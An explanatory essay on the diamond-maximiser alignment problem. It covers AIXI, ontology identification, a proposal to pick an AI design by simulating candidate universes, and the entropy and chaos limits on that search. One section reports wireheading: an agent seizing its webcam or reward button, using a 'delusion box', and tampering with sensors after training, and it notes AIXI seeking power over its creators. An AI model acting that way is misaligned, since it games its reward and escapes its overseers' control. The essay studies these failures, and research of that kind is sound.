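# Solving the diamond-maximiser problem by searching over world-models, and where the approach breaks down

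## What is the diamond-maximiser problem, and why pose it?

The diamond-maximiser problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The task is to describe a computer program that, on a large enough computer, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early writers, posed it in April 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Diamond is an example goal that takes only a few sentences to define, so a failure to specify the program can't be blamed on a vague goal.

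The program has to be an agent, something that chooses actions for their consequences, and a diamond maximiser is an agent whose only goal is to create as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for an "unbounded" program, whose author may ignore how much computation it needs. The computer that runs it is finite, but larger than physics would allow. To succeed, the program must create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. A formula on paper would count as a solution if it would work when run on such a computer.

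### The definition of diamond

A carbon atom, for the purposes of the problem, is any nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds made of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, covers a whole history of the universe: it is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. Yudkowsky measures that time as Minkowskian interval, which for a single atom is its proper time, the time that a clock travelling with the atom would show. In symbols:

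$$\text{utility}(h) = \sum_{c} \int \mathbf{1}\big[\,c \text{ has exactly four carbon neighbours at time } \tau\,\big]\, d\tau$$

Here $h$ is the history, $c$ runs over every carbon atom in it, and $\tau$ is that atom's proper time. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

So a thousand atoms that spend one year deep inside a crystal add a thousand atom-years to the score. Atoms on the surface add nothing, because they have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so one large stone scores higher than the same carbon ground to dust. A diamond also scores more the longer it lasts. Under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about how long a crystal existed, so the score uses proper time, which gives every observer the same total.

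Yudkowsky leaves some details of the definition to the reader, including what exactly counts as a bond and how much of a quantum system must be in the bonded state. He thinks any sharp definition will do as long as it doesn't give its highest score to something nobody would call diamond. This is a real concern, because some materials meet the definition without being diamond. An early version required each carbon atom to be bonded to three others instead of four, until a reader named Malcolm Ocean queried it. Carbon bonded to three neighbours is graphite, so a flawless optimiser built to that version would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

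### What the choice of diamond removes, and what it leaves

Attempts to specify a goal for a powerful AI usually run into the complexity of value, the claim that what humans care about has no short description. Making diamond the goal avoids this difficulty. In theory, it also avoids two related problems, "edge instantiation", where the best-scoring outcome is a bizarre extreme of what the designer asked for, and "unforeseen maximums", where the best-scoring outcome is one the designer never considered. Assuming unlimited computation removes the other standard excuse, that a method would work if it didn't take too long to run.

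Yudkowsky's main reason for posing the problem is that, if it stays hard after both concessions, complicated values and scarce computing power cannot be the whole reason why alignment is hard. He also argues, more rhetorically, that people who cannot say how to make lots of diamond with unlimited computing power have little reason to expect to create something of real value with limited power. Both arguments rely on there being no known solution, which is weaker than a proof that no solution exists. The choice of diamond as an example has been in dispute since the alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on the page.

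The problem remains hard even with these concessions. The computer, however large, is a physical object inside the universe it is supposed to rearrange. The agent must therefore keep its goal intact when it rewrites its own code or builds other agents to work for it. It must also work out that an anvil dropped on its processor would end its calculations, which is hard for a design that treats its own thinking as outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of such obstacles, describes agents that must rely on models small enough to fit inside the world they model, and must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can change or work against each other.

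Other agents make the problem harder. Some may be able to predict what the diamond maximiser will do and act on that prediction before it moves, which decision theorists call a Newcomblike situation. Two computers of equal size also cannot each fully simulate the other, so even a vast machine has to guess the results of calculations it has not carried out. This is called logical uncertainty, and adding hardware does not remove it if the other agents have more hardware too.

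Yudkowsky therefore states an easier version, the unreflective diamond maximiser. Its program runs on a "Cartesian hypercomputer", an enormously powerful machine outside the physical world. The machine receives sensor readings and outputs actions, but nothing in the world can damage or alter it. The universe around it obeys ordinary cause and effect, and the program faces no Newcomblike problems because it meets no agents like itself. Christiano suggested an intermediate version, set in a world full of hypercomputers that can answer questions about one another's behaviour, which would remove the limits on computing but keep the self-reference. The unreflective version removes both, which Yudkowsky thinks plausibly leaves one main difficulty, and he uses this version as the central illustration of that difficulty.

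That difficulty is ontology identification, the problem of locating what a goal refers to inside a world-model whose form the designers did not know in advance. An agent that plans needs a world-model, a description of the laws and state of a universe from which its future can be computed. Every world-model has an ontology, the kinds of thing it treats as existing. In a model built from atoms, a diamond is a list of carbon atoms with their bonds. A model of the same diamond built from protons, neutrons and electrons does not contain the word "carbon", though clumps of six protons are easy to find in it. A model built from quantum fields has no separate particles to list, only fields with values, so a program that counts carbon atoms in the atomic model will not run on it.

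Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides the difficulty into two problems, both of which must be solved to give the agent a usable goal. First, the designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but something unknown may lie beneath the quarks. Second, even designers who know the physics may be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model, because the model consists of ones and zeroes in a format that no human chose.

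### AIXI and the simplicity prior

Most reasoning about agents with unlimited computing power starts from AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, still treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

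AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it sends out an action and gets back an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

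- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last one, so $m$ sets the agent's lifetime.
- $a_k$ is the action in cycle $k$; $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and the reward that come back.
- $q$ is a program, and each program is one hypothesis about how the environment turns actions into observations and rewards.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is what $q$ outputs when it receives those actions.
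- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight that $q$ carries.
- $\sum$ adds up over possibilities, $\max$ takes the best value, and $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves the best value.

The line is easier to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the agent's entire past and then continue it in one particular way. The square bracket holds the total reward from now on in that continuation. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ choose an action, average over what the world might return, and repeat until cycle $m$. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, except that it considers an opponent's replies where this agent averages over what the world might do.

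A toy case that ignores all later cycles shows how AIXI learns. Only two programs fit the past. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The other is 12 bits long and predicts the reverse. Left scores $2^{-10}$ and right scores $2^{-12}$, so AIXI presses left. If the reward turns out to be 0, the shorter program has made a false prediction and drops out of the sum for good, so AIXI presses right next time.

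The weights in that example are a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis more initial probability the shorter the program that describes it. The factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the chance of producing exactly the program $q$ if a fair coin toss determines each bit fed to the machine $U$. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight.

But a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. Hutter lets the designer fix any reasonable $U$, and what counts as reasonable matters a good deal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. No computer can run AIXI either, because the rule ranges over infinitely many programs. Hutter calls it limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce successive approximations that settle on the right answer, but there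 is no general way to tell when they have settled. A cut-down variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$, so it would fit on Yudkowsky's unphysically large but finite machine.

AIXI also fits the unreflective problem because it sits outside its environment and exchanges signals with it across a clean boundary. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, lists this Cartesian boundary among the standing criticisms of AIXI as a theory of intelligence. This criticism does not apply to the unreflective diamond maximiser, since the problem assumes the boundary. A natural first attempt is therefore to give AIXI the goal of maximising diamonds.

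### Why a goal about pictures of diamonds fails

AIXI maximises reward, which it receives as an input. The simplest way to modify it to pursue diamonds would be to point a webcam at the world and give it one unit of reward for every diamond in view. Arbital describes how the agent then builds another machine that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Displaying pictures takes far fewer resources than making a planet's worth of diamond, and AIXI's action rule doesn't distinguish between the two because it adds up only the reward the agent receives.

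Arbital's *Environmental goals* considers a simpler case, in which a human watches a plate and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. The designers intended only one way to get the reward, but a capable agent has several others: it can make cheap fake apricots, take control of the button, change how a button press registers as a signal, or take over the reward channel directly. Adding another sensor to detect cheating only postpones the problem, since the agent may eventually learn to interfere with that sensor too.

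This problem is hard to notice because the scheme can work for a while. Arbital proposes a toy model, which nobody had tested at the time of writing, with a hidden variable $E_1$ that stands for the apricot really being on the plate. During training, the agent's actions stay within a narrow range in which the reward always equals $E_1$. Afterwards the range widens, and the agent can reach easier rewards for which $E_1$ is 0. One would expect an agent trained by current methods to produce apricots in the first phase and stop in the second, with no warning in its behaviour during training.

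*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts a more formal version of the worry, in which Ring and Orseau give an agent a "delusion box" that it can use to rewrite its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent that uses the box gets the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle, whereas its expected average without the box is below 1. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent will choose the box, and they argue the same for agents that seek to reach a goal in their observations or to predict them. The 2011 paper points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. Still, the argument about the reward-seeking agent is hard to fault, given that the box exists and the agent knows how to use it.

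The fault may lie with reward in particular. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI so that it can maximise a utility function over its whole interaction history, the full record of its actions and inputs. Part of the motivation is that standard AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. In principle, a utility function over histories could make the agent pursue real diamond, by scoring each history by the amount of diamond one should expect the universe to contain given that record. Because the record includes the agent's own actions, a history in which the agent hung a screen in front of its webcam would earn no credit for the pictures that followed.

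But to write that function down, someone must already know how to infer the quantity of diamond in the world from the record of inputs that world produced, which was the original difficulty. The gap is the same for any goal. In Yudkowsky (2016), *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, the intended goal is to cure cancer, and the designers show the AI healthy patients. The AI receives a pattern of pixels, and the patients are the hidden cause of that pattern, just as the diamond is the hidden cause of its picture. The goal has to refer to the cause.

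Causes of that kind appear only in a model of the world behind the inputs. AIXI does have models in a sense, because each program $q$ must generate the inputs it predicts. A programmer knows what the outputs of $q$ mean, since they have to match the stream of bits from the webcam, but knows nothing else about $q$. Even if a successful $q$ contained an atom-by-atom simulation of the Earth, there would be no general rule for finding the carbon in its memory. Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is implicit in its programs. This doesn't matter for a reward maximiser, because the reward is part of the output. A diamond maximiser needs hypotheses whose contents a programmer can interpret, such as a universe simulated from physics that the programmer wrote down.

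## How would one choose an AI by simulating candidate universes?

One proposed solution to the diamond-maximiser problem is to simulate the universe with each possible AI design in it, measure how much diamond results, and build the design that produces the most. It began as an answer to an application problem that the alignment researchers Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar set for applicants to their research-training stream. The approach avoids the question of how to give an agent a goal, because nobody has to write the concept of diamond into the AI or understand how the winning AI thinks. Only the simulator needs a definition of diamond, and its programmers know what its variables stand for.

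The procedure first looks for our own universe among a vast number of candidates, each a fully specified world-model. It then searches for an AI design by testing designs in the remaining candidates.

### Finding our universe

Physicists and engineers start by writing a simulator from the best laws they have. Current quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, so the simulator can't model everything from elementary particles up. Instead, it models molecules and larger things, using general relativity and the approximate laws that people already use for chemistry or electricity. Where a quantum effect matters, as in molecular vibration, the programmers enter the measured behaviour and leave out its cause. Writing the simulator would be a huge job even with an unlimited computer to test each draft on.

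The laws alone don't determine which universe we live in, because the simulator can start from any initial state. To choose among these states, the designers supply boundary conditions, which are known facts and sensor readings about the past that a candidate universe must reproduce.

Some of these facts are approximate. For example, a region with given coordinates in space and time might contain between X and Y tonnes of some material, or between five and ten billion "approximate humans", meaning physical systems with roughly the right materials and properties. Many strange universes fit any single fact of this kind, including some with the right tonnage of material in the right place but no Earth. A very large number of these facts together should leave only universes with something like the Earth and its observable surroundings.

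Those universes still differ in small details, so the designers add precise readings from reliable sensors all over the Earth. The sensors record arbitrary things, such as the concentration of a gas at one moment or the exact frequency of some incoming light. Each reading, paired with a close estimate of the sensor's position, eliminates nearly all the universes that resemble ours but turned out slightly differently.

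The computer then lists every initial state that roughly matches what physicists believe about the universe seconds after the Big Bang. It runs each one forward for billions of years and discards any that break a boundary condition. If the laws can also be run backwards, it might be better to start from the present, where the conditions are strictest, and check which candidates lead back to something like the Big Bang.

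If nothing survives, or if the survivors look nothing like each other, the physicists recheck the facts and sensors, or change the laws, and run everything again. This could take decades, and it makes people part of the procedure, whereas Yudkowsky asked for a program. The proposal acknowledges that going back to the computer repeatedly may count as cheating. Running detailed simulations of the physicists' brains on the computer might avoid this by fitting all the revising into one run.

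Ideally, only one candidate survives. The author expects many to survive, all nearly identical around the Earth but different in remote details, such as the velocity of one molecule three billion light years away. In that case, the design search averages over all of them.

Cosmologists already do something similar at a much coarser scale. *The Manticore Project I* (2025) reconstructs the matter in our cosmic neighbourhood from a galaxy catalogue called 2M++. An algorithm called BORG infers the range of initial conditions that could have produced those galaxies, and a gravity simulation evolves samples from that range to the present. *Validating Digital Twins of the Local Universe with the Thermal Sunyaev-Zel'dovich Signal* (2026) explains how the inference works. BORG proposes a density for every cell of a three-dimensional grid a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, calculates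 how many galaxies a survey should find in each place, and compares this with the real counts. *The Manticore Project II* (2026) applies the method to five galaxy surveys together, over a region billions of light years across.

These reconstructions support the general plan of inferring a beginning from present observations, though they produce a collection of possible universes rather than a single one. But they are far from what the diamond search needs. They reconstruct the density of matter in large cells, not molecules. BORG also gives each possible beginning a probability, so a slightly wrong observation only shifts the odds, whereas under a pass-or-fail test one faulty sensor would eliminate the real universe. The method also takes the laws as an input. Two sets of simulations in the validation study take their cosmological parameters from different sources, the Planck satellite's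 data and the Dark Energy Survey.

### Testing every design

The design search uses the same hardware throughout, an ordinary, finite supercomputer with blank memory, separate from the unlimited computer that runs the search. A "design" is one complete setting of the supercomputer's memory bits. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ settings, so even 1,024 bytes would give about $10^{2466}$ designs, and the search tries all of them in every surviving universe. Almost all would leave the machine doing nothing useful, but they include every program that fits in the memory, including any AI that could turn galaxies into diamond.

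For each design, the simulator starts the supercomputer with that memory, simulates the future and calculates a diamond score representing the amount of diamond in it. If the physicists have extended their model down to atoms, the simulator can count carbon bonds directly. If not, it might switch to a rough atomic model wherever it finds a lot of carbon, though the author calls this highly speculative. The last resort is to recognise diamond by its large-scale properties, using rules such as "a material like X under conditions Y turns into diamond".

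The proposal offers two versions of the score. Write $M(\tau)$ for the number of moles of diamond at time $\tau$, $t$ for the time up to which the world-model describes the past, and $t+s$ for the moment when the AI starts. The designers can choose a date, $x$ years after the start, and score only the diamond that exists then. Or they can add up diamond over all later time:

$$\sigma_{\text{date}} = M(t+s+x) \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{sum}} = \int_{t+s}^{\infty} M(\tau)\, d\tau$$

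Measuring the diamond on a chosen date and summing it over time can rank designs differently. Suppose design P makes 100 tonnes of diamond just before the chosen date and loses all of it a year later, while design Q reaches 60 tonnes by the same date and keeps them for a century. P scores higher on the date itself, with 100 tonnes to Q's 60, but Q scores higher on the sum, with 6,000 tonne-years to P's 100. The sum is closer to Yudkowsky's utility, but $M(\tau)$ requires one clock for the whole universe, whereas he gives each atom its own.

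The sum also has no obvious place to stop. If the physics predicts an end of the universe, the simulation ends there. If it doesn't, the proposal assumes the simulated universe has only finitely many possible states. A deterministic simulation with finitely many states must eventually revisit one, and then it repeats the same loop forever. The computer can therefore run until a state recurs and use the average amount of diamond over the loop as the score.

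This works only because the number of states is finite. Without that assumption, no general method can tell whether a simulation will ever repeat. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, derives other limits on simulated universes from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can answer a non-trivial question about what programs compute correctly for every program.

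Small errors in the simulation could create loops that the real universe would never enter. The loop rule also ignores everything that happens before the loop begins. A design that maintained a galaxy's worth of diamond for a trillion years and then lost it would score no better than a design that made none, if both futures ended in the same loop. So a designer who cares about diamond in the next trillion years would do better to choose a distant end date and add up the diamond until then.

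### Averaging over small errors

Even a surviving universe that looks right to physicists will contain small mistakes, so the search also runs each design in slightly altered copies of that universe. The simulator describes each molecule, or larger clump of matter, with a list of numbers. It makes a copy by picking one of these numbers at random and changing it a little, and it can repeat this to make copies with more changes. The design's average score includes every copy but gives less weight to those with more changes. Physicists inspect the copies before the search begins, in case a few bizarre ones would dominate the average.

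The proposal doesn't give a formula for the weights. One natural choice, halving a copy's weight for every alteration, would favour copies that hardly resemble our universe. If the model contains $N$ numbers, each of which the simulator can either alter or leave alone, there are so many more ways to alter many numbers than to alter a few that most of the total weight ends up on copies with about a third of their numbers changed. To keep the average number of alterations to about one, each alteration has to divide the weight by roughly $N$.

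The designers then build the design with the highest average. The author considers starting it off with an internet connection or a fleet of drones, but decides against it because a search this wide should find designs that can get their own means of acting on the world. If the search doesn't find one, something has gone badly wrong, and the chosen design is safer without that help.

The winner could in principle be something other than an agent, such as a pattern that makes any human who sees it care only about diamonds and also makes people clever enough to spread across the galaxy. The author still expects an agent to win, because a design has to do well in many slightly different universes, and a system that observes its surroundings and adapts to them can do that.

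### The procedure as one formula

The proposal describes all this in words. In symbols, the chosen design $d^*$ is:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in \{0,1\}^n} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{u \in S} \; \sum_{v \in V(u)} w(v)\, \sigma\big(F(v,d)\big)$$

$$S = \{\,u \in C : u \text{ satisfies every condition in } B\,\}$$

- $C$ is the set of candidate universes, and $B$ is the list of boundary conditions.
- $S$ is the set of survivors, and $|S|$ is how many there are.
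- $V(u)$ contains the survivor $u$ and its altered copies. $w(v)$ is the weight of copy $v$, and the weights for each survivor add up to 1.
- $d$ is a setting of the supercomputer's $n$ memory bits.
- $F(v,d)$ is the future of universe $v$ if the supercomputer starts at $t+s$ with $d$ in its memory.
- $\sigma$ is either version of the diamond score.

Like AIXI, the formula picks whatever does best on average over many hypotheses, but it gives every surviving hypothesis equal weight instead of using AIXI's simplicity prior. A variant that searches all mathematical universes may need such a prior. The formula also differs from AIXI in choosing only once, and it leaves any further learning to the design it picks.

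### A toy case

For example, a universe of ten cells, each either on or off, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible starting states, and a fixed rule determines how each one develops. If six sensors each report one independent bit about the past, each report eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, leaving about $1{,}024 / 64 = 16$.

Suppose Design A carries out a fixed sequence of moves that happens to work perfectly from one starting state and fails from all others, while Design B observes its surroundings and reacts to them.

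| Design | Score in survivor 1 | Score in each of the other 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |

B produces more diamond than A on average. If the designers had used survivor 1 as their only model, they would have built A, which produces no diamond in any of the other 15 universes.

Averaging doesn't always favour the cautious design, however. If A scored more than 192 in survivor 1, it would also have the higher average, despite failing in the other 15 survivors. If all 16 survivors are equally likely to be the real universe, the average is the expected amount of diamond, so an agent that wants as much diamond as possible should choose A. Better observations can also favour A. If a seventh sensor left eight survivors, including survivor 1, A would average 20 and beat B.

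Testing altered copies lowers A's score even for survivor 1. Suppose the search also tests the ten copies of survivor 1 with one cell flipped, weights each the same as the original, and A's sequence fails in every one. A's score for survivor 1 drops from 160 to $160/11$, or about 14.5, while B still scores 12 if it can adjust to the flipped cell.

### The computer inside its own simulation

Unlike the toy universe, the real universe contains the computer that runs the search. Between $t$ and $t+s$, that computer is testing designs, so to simulate this interval faithfully, it would have to simulate itself simulating the interval, and so on without end. The filter that finds our universe avoids this problem because its boundary conditions all lie in the past, so the simulated history can stop before the computation begins.

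If the designers skipped the interval by making the AI suddenly appear at its coordinates at $t+s$, its presence would contradict whatever the laws had put there, because the simulator calculates the universe at $t+s$ from the universe at $t$.

The proposal's remedy is to seal the computer in a rigid, insulated box with no gas inside, so that as little information as possible passes through the walls. One compartment holds the unlimited computer, and another holds the supercomputer with its blank memory. When the search finishes, a machine writes the winning design into the memory, following fixed steps that take a fixed time. The machine and the unlimited computer then go idle in predetermined states. When the box opens, the designers could have described everything inside beforehand except the contents of the memory.

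The simulator can now model everything until the box is complete, then stop modelling the inside and treat that region as empty, or as a lump of matter with a small, known gravitational and electromagnetic field. At $t+s$ it fills the region back in, with the design under test in the supercomputer's memory. This causes a sudden jump in the simulated physics. One suggested way to smooth the jump is to use a rough probabilistic model of the box's interior, averaged over the ways it could have reached its final state. This model doesn't restart the regress because it is too coarse to reproduce the computation.

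The search must wait until the box closes, because the simulator still covers the computer until then. The box must also open at a time fixed in advance. If it opened whenever the search finished, people outside would learn something about the computation from the delay, and their next actions would depend on a process the simulator left out. The author accepts that some heat and gravity will always get through.

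The author describes the regress as uncomputable, which is too strong. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe can in principle contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a Turing machine can reproduce how the universe develops and that the universe can run any Turing machine. It then uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which, roughly, lets a program work with a complete description of itself. Wolpert claims only that such a simulation is logically possible, and doesn't ask whether the known laws of physics allow it.

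Self-simulation wouldn't make the design search work anyway. A faithful simulation of our universe shows what actually happens, so it includes only the design that the computer chooses. The search also requires knowing what would have happened with every other design. These results must be available before the AI starts, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a universe can simulate its own future before it happens.

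An earlier result limits what the computer can predict even about the real future. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that for any device that is part of the universe it makes predictions about, there is some yes-or-no question the device cannot be sure of answering correctly. Wolpert's example is a computer that displays "yes" or "no" at time $t$ in a universe with deterministic laws. Let $G$ be the set of all states of the universe in which it displays "yes" at $t$, and let $H$ be the set of states that $G$ turns into by some later time. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside $H$ at that later time. If it displays "yes", the universe is in $G$ and will end up in $H$, so the right answer was "no". If it displays "no", the universe is outside $G$ and will end up outside $H$ (assuming different states never merge into one), so the right answer was "yes".

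The computer gets this wrong no matter how powerful it is or how long it runs, even if its program contains the correct answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents these limits as applying to anything a physical agent might predict, observe, control or remember.

But the impossible question is about the computer's own answer, and few questions are like that. Wolpert also shows that some device could reliably answer any single question that has multiple possible answers. The important issue for the diamond search is therefore how the computer's actions affect the future. If the box works perfectly, the computer affects the outside world only through the bits it leaves in the supercomputer's memory. The simulator can try each setting of those bits in turn, so the theorem doesn't prevent the search from working. If the box leaks, the future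 also depends on details of the computation, and the predicted diamond scores may be wrong for reasons the simulator cannot detect.

The sealed box doesn't address the problem of a second computer of the same kind elsewhere in the universe. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both reliably predict each other's conclusions if every way of setting up one is compatible with every way of setting up the other. The box also doesn't help after it opens, because the unlimited computer is still there and any AI that wanted diamonds would have a strong reason to switch it back on. The simulator would then have to simulate a machine as powerful as itself, which brings back the regress. The designers could prevent this by adding a fixed step in which the computer destroys itself before the box opens.

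None of this arises in Yudkowsky's unreflective version of the problem. The computer is outside the physical world there, so the simulation doesn't have to include it, and the only thing left to handle is the moment when the winning design enters the supercomputer's memory. The proposal therefore resolves the circularity fairly cleanly in this easier problem, but needs a set of patches to deal with it in the harder one.

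### The author's odds

The author gives the general idea about a 30% chance of working if the proposal discusses all the important problems, and no more than 15% overall, because it probably overlooks some. These figures are personal judgements. If any overlooked problem would be fatal, they imply at least a 50% chance that one exists. The author puts the probability of everything going to plan at "basically zero", but hopes that a rough model of the universe will be good enough to pick out a capable diamond maximiser. Of the known problems, the author worries most that hostile agents inside the simulated universes might hijack the search.

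## Can observations single out the universe we are in?

Observations made on Earth cannot narrow the candidate universes down to one, even if the simulator's laws are exactly right. The proposal assumes that many will remain, but it relies on them being nearly identical around the Earth and on their differences elsewhere not changing which design is best.

### Counting the candidates

The boundary conditions have to pick out one state of the universe from all those that fit a rough description of it seconds after the Big Bang. Entropy measures how many states a rough description leaves open. If $W$ states fit the description, the entropy is $S = k \ln W$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one of them is:

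$$N = \log_2 W = \frac{S}{k \ln 2}$$

Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, put the entropy of the light in today's observable universe at $5.40 \times 10^{89}\,k$ and that of the neutrinos left over from the Big Bang at $5.16 \times 10^{89}\,k$. Nearly all of this entropy dates from the first fraction of a second, because the mixture of hot particles changed reversibly after that, which adds no entropy. The same region therefore had an entropy of about $10^{90}\,k$ when it was seconds old, so $N$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{90}$ bits. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, repeated the calculation with newer cosmological data, and their figures also give about $1.5 \times 10^{90}$ bits.

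Sensors on Earth could record only a tiny part of this. A trillion sensors that each recorded a billion bits a second for a century would produce about $3 \times 10^{30}$ bits. A generous upper limit is one bit for every atom in the Earth, or about $10^{50}$. An independent bit eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so the number of survivors is roughly:

$$|S| \approx 2^{\,1.5 \times 10^{90} \,-\, 10^{50}}$$

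The subtraction changes the exponent by less than one part in $10^{40}$. A bigger recorder wouldn't help much. According to Profumo and colleagues, the universe has an entropy of around $10^{10}\,k$ per proton or neutron, so a memory storing one bit in every atom of the observable universe would still be too small by a factor of about ten billion. Most of the missing information is in light and neutrinos that never reach the Earth.

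The designers could ignore regions that the universe's expansion carries away too fast for any AI from Earth to reach. By Egan and Lineweaver's figures, the light and neutrinos in the remaining region have a combined entropy of about $4 \times 10^{88}\,k$, which is still about $6 \times 10^{88}$ bits.

Running the laws backwards from the present means searching through far more candidate states than starting from the beginning. Today's observable universe has a total entropy of about $3 \times 10^{104}\,k$, nearly all of it in supermassive black holes, so vastly more states fit a rough description of the present than of the beginning. If the laws never merge two states into one, at most one in about $e^{3 \times 10^{104}}$ of those present states can have come from the right kind of beginning. An unlimited computer could still find them.

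### Coarser models

The proposed simulator models molecules and larger objects, so it could leave out most of the light and all of the neutrinos. The gas and stars in Egan and Lineweaver's budget have an entropy of about $8 \times 10^{81}\,k$, or $1.2 \times 10^{82}$ bits. That figure is for today's gas, so it is only a rough guide to the number of possible beginnings, but it is still about $10^{32}$ times the number of bits in a record with one bit for every atom in the Earth.

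The record could determine the state of only a very coarse model. If each cell of a grid took 100 bits to describe, $10^{50}$ bits would cover the observable universe with cells about 70 million kilometres wide, or half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. With the record from the trillion sensors, the cells would be about 24 light years wide. A better grid would have small cells near the Earth and large ones elsewhere. But even a record with one bit for each of the Earth's atoms couldn't determine their state, because an atom of ordinary rock has a few bits of entropy.

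A coarse model with few possible states can also leave too few candidates that match the observations. If there are $2^N$ candidates and the sensors supply $K$ independent bits, about $2^{N-K}$ candidates will match by chance. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $K = 1{,}100$, that is $2^{-100}$, so none will. The candidate that represents the real universe will probably not match either, because precise readings depend on details smaller than a cell, which a coarse model does not track. The designers would then have to accept approximate matches and decide how close a match must be.

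The cosmological reconstructions described earlier already work this way. The data in *The Manticore Project II* cover 27 blocks of space, divided into cells about 19 million light years wide. The blocks contain about 450 million unknown starting values and 1,664,630 observed galaxies, or roughly 270 unknowns for each galaxy (although empty patches of sky are informative too). The reconstruction produces 15 possible sets of starting values. The researchers randomly fill in details smaller than a cell before running each set forward at higher resolution.

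They also warn that the fast, approximate calculation of gravity in their search could distort the inferred initial conditions. If the calculation had a consistent bias, the initial conditions would absorb part of it, because the algorithm adjusts them until the galaxies come out in the right places. The researchers check for this by running the same initial conditions through a more accurate gravity code.

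In the diamond search, too, a candidate world-model could match every sensor reading because errors in its starting state cancel errors in its approximate physics. Nothing ensures that the errors will keep cancelling after the last reading, when the design search begins.

### Why a shared past does not guarantee a shared future

A system is chaotic if small differences between two of its states grow exponentially. In the simplest example, the whole state of the universe is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, it loses the 1. The only sensor reports "low" if the number is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise. Here are two universes that start 0.001 apart:

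| Step | Universe A | Universe B | Gap | Reading in A | Reading in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 | low | low |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 | high | high |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.004 | low | low |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.008 | low | low |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 | high | high |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.032 | high | high |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.064 | low | low |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 | low | high |

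If the designers run their filter after step 6, both universes pass because they give the same seven readings, but they differ at the next step. Collecting more readings doesn't help predict the next one, since each reading reveals one binary digit of the starting number, and that digit has no effect on later steps. However long the record, the surviving starting numbers split evenly between those that give "low" next and those that give "high".

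Colliding balls behave in a similar way. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate how an error $\Delta_0$ in the line of a ball's path grows over $n$ collisions:

$$\Delta_n = \Delta_0 \left(1 + \frac{2l}{r}\right)^n$$

Here $r$ is the ball's radius and $l$ is the average distance it travels between collisions. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the error grows about 70-fold with each collision, or slightly more than six doublings. An initial error of $5 \times 10^{-17}$ metres, much smaller than a proton, reaches about a nanometre after four collisions and 0.4 millimetres after seven. After the eighth it is about 3 centimetres, roughly the ball's radius, and the designers can no longer calculate which ball it will hit next. To predict one more collision, they would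 need to know the starting position 70 times more precisely.

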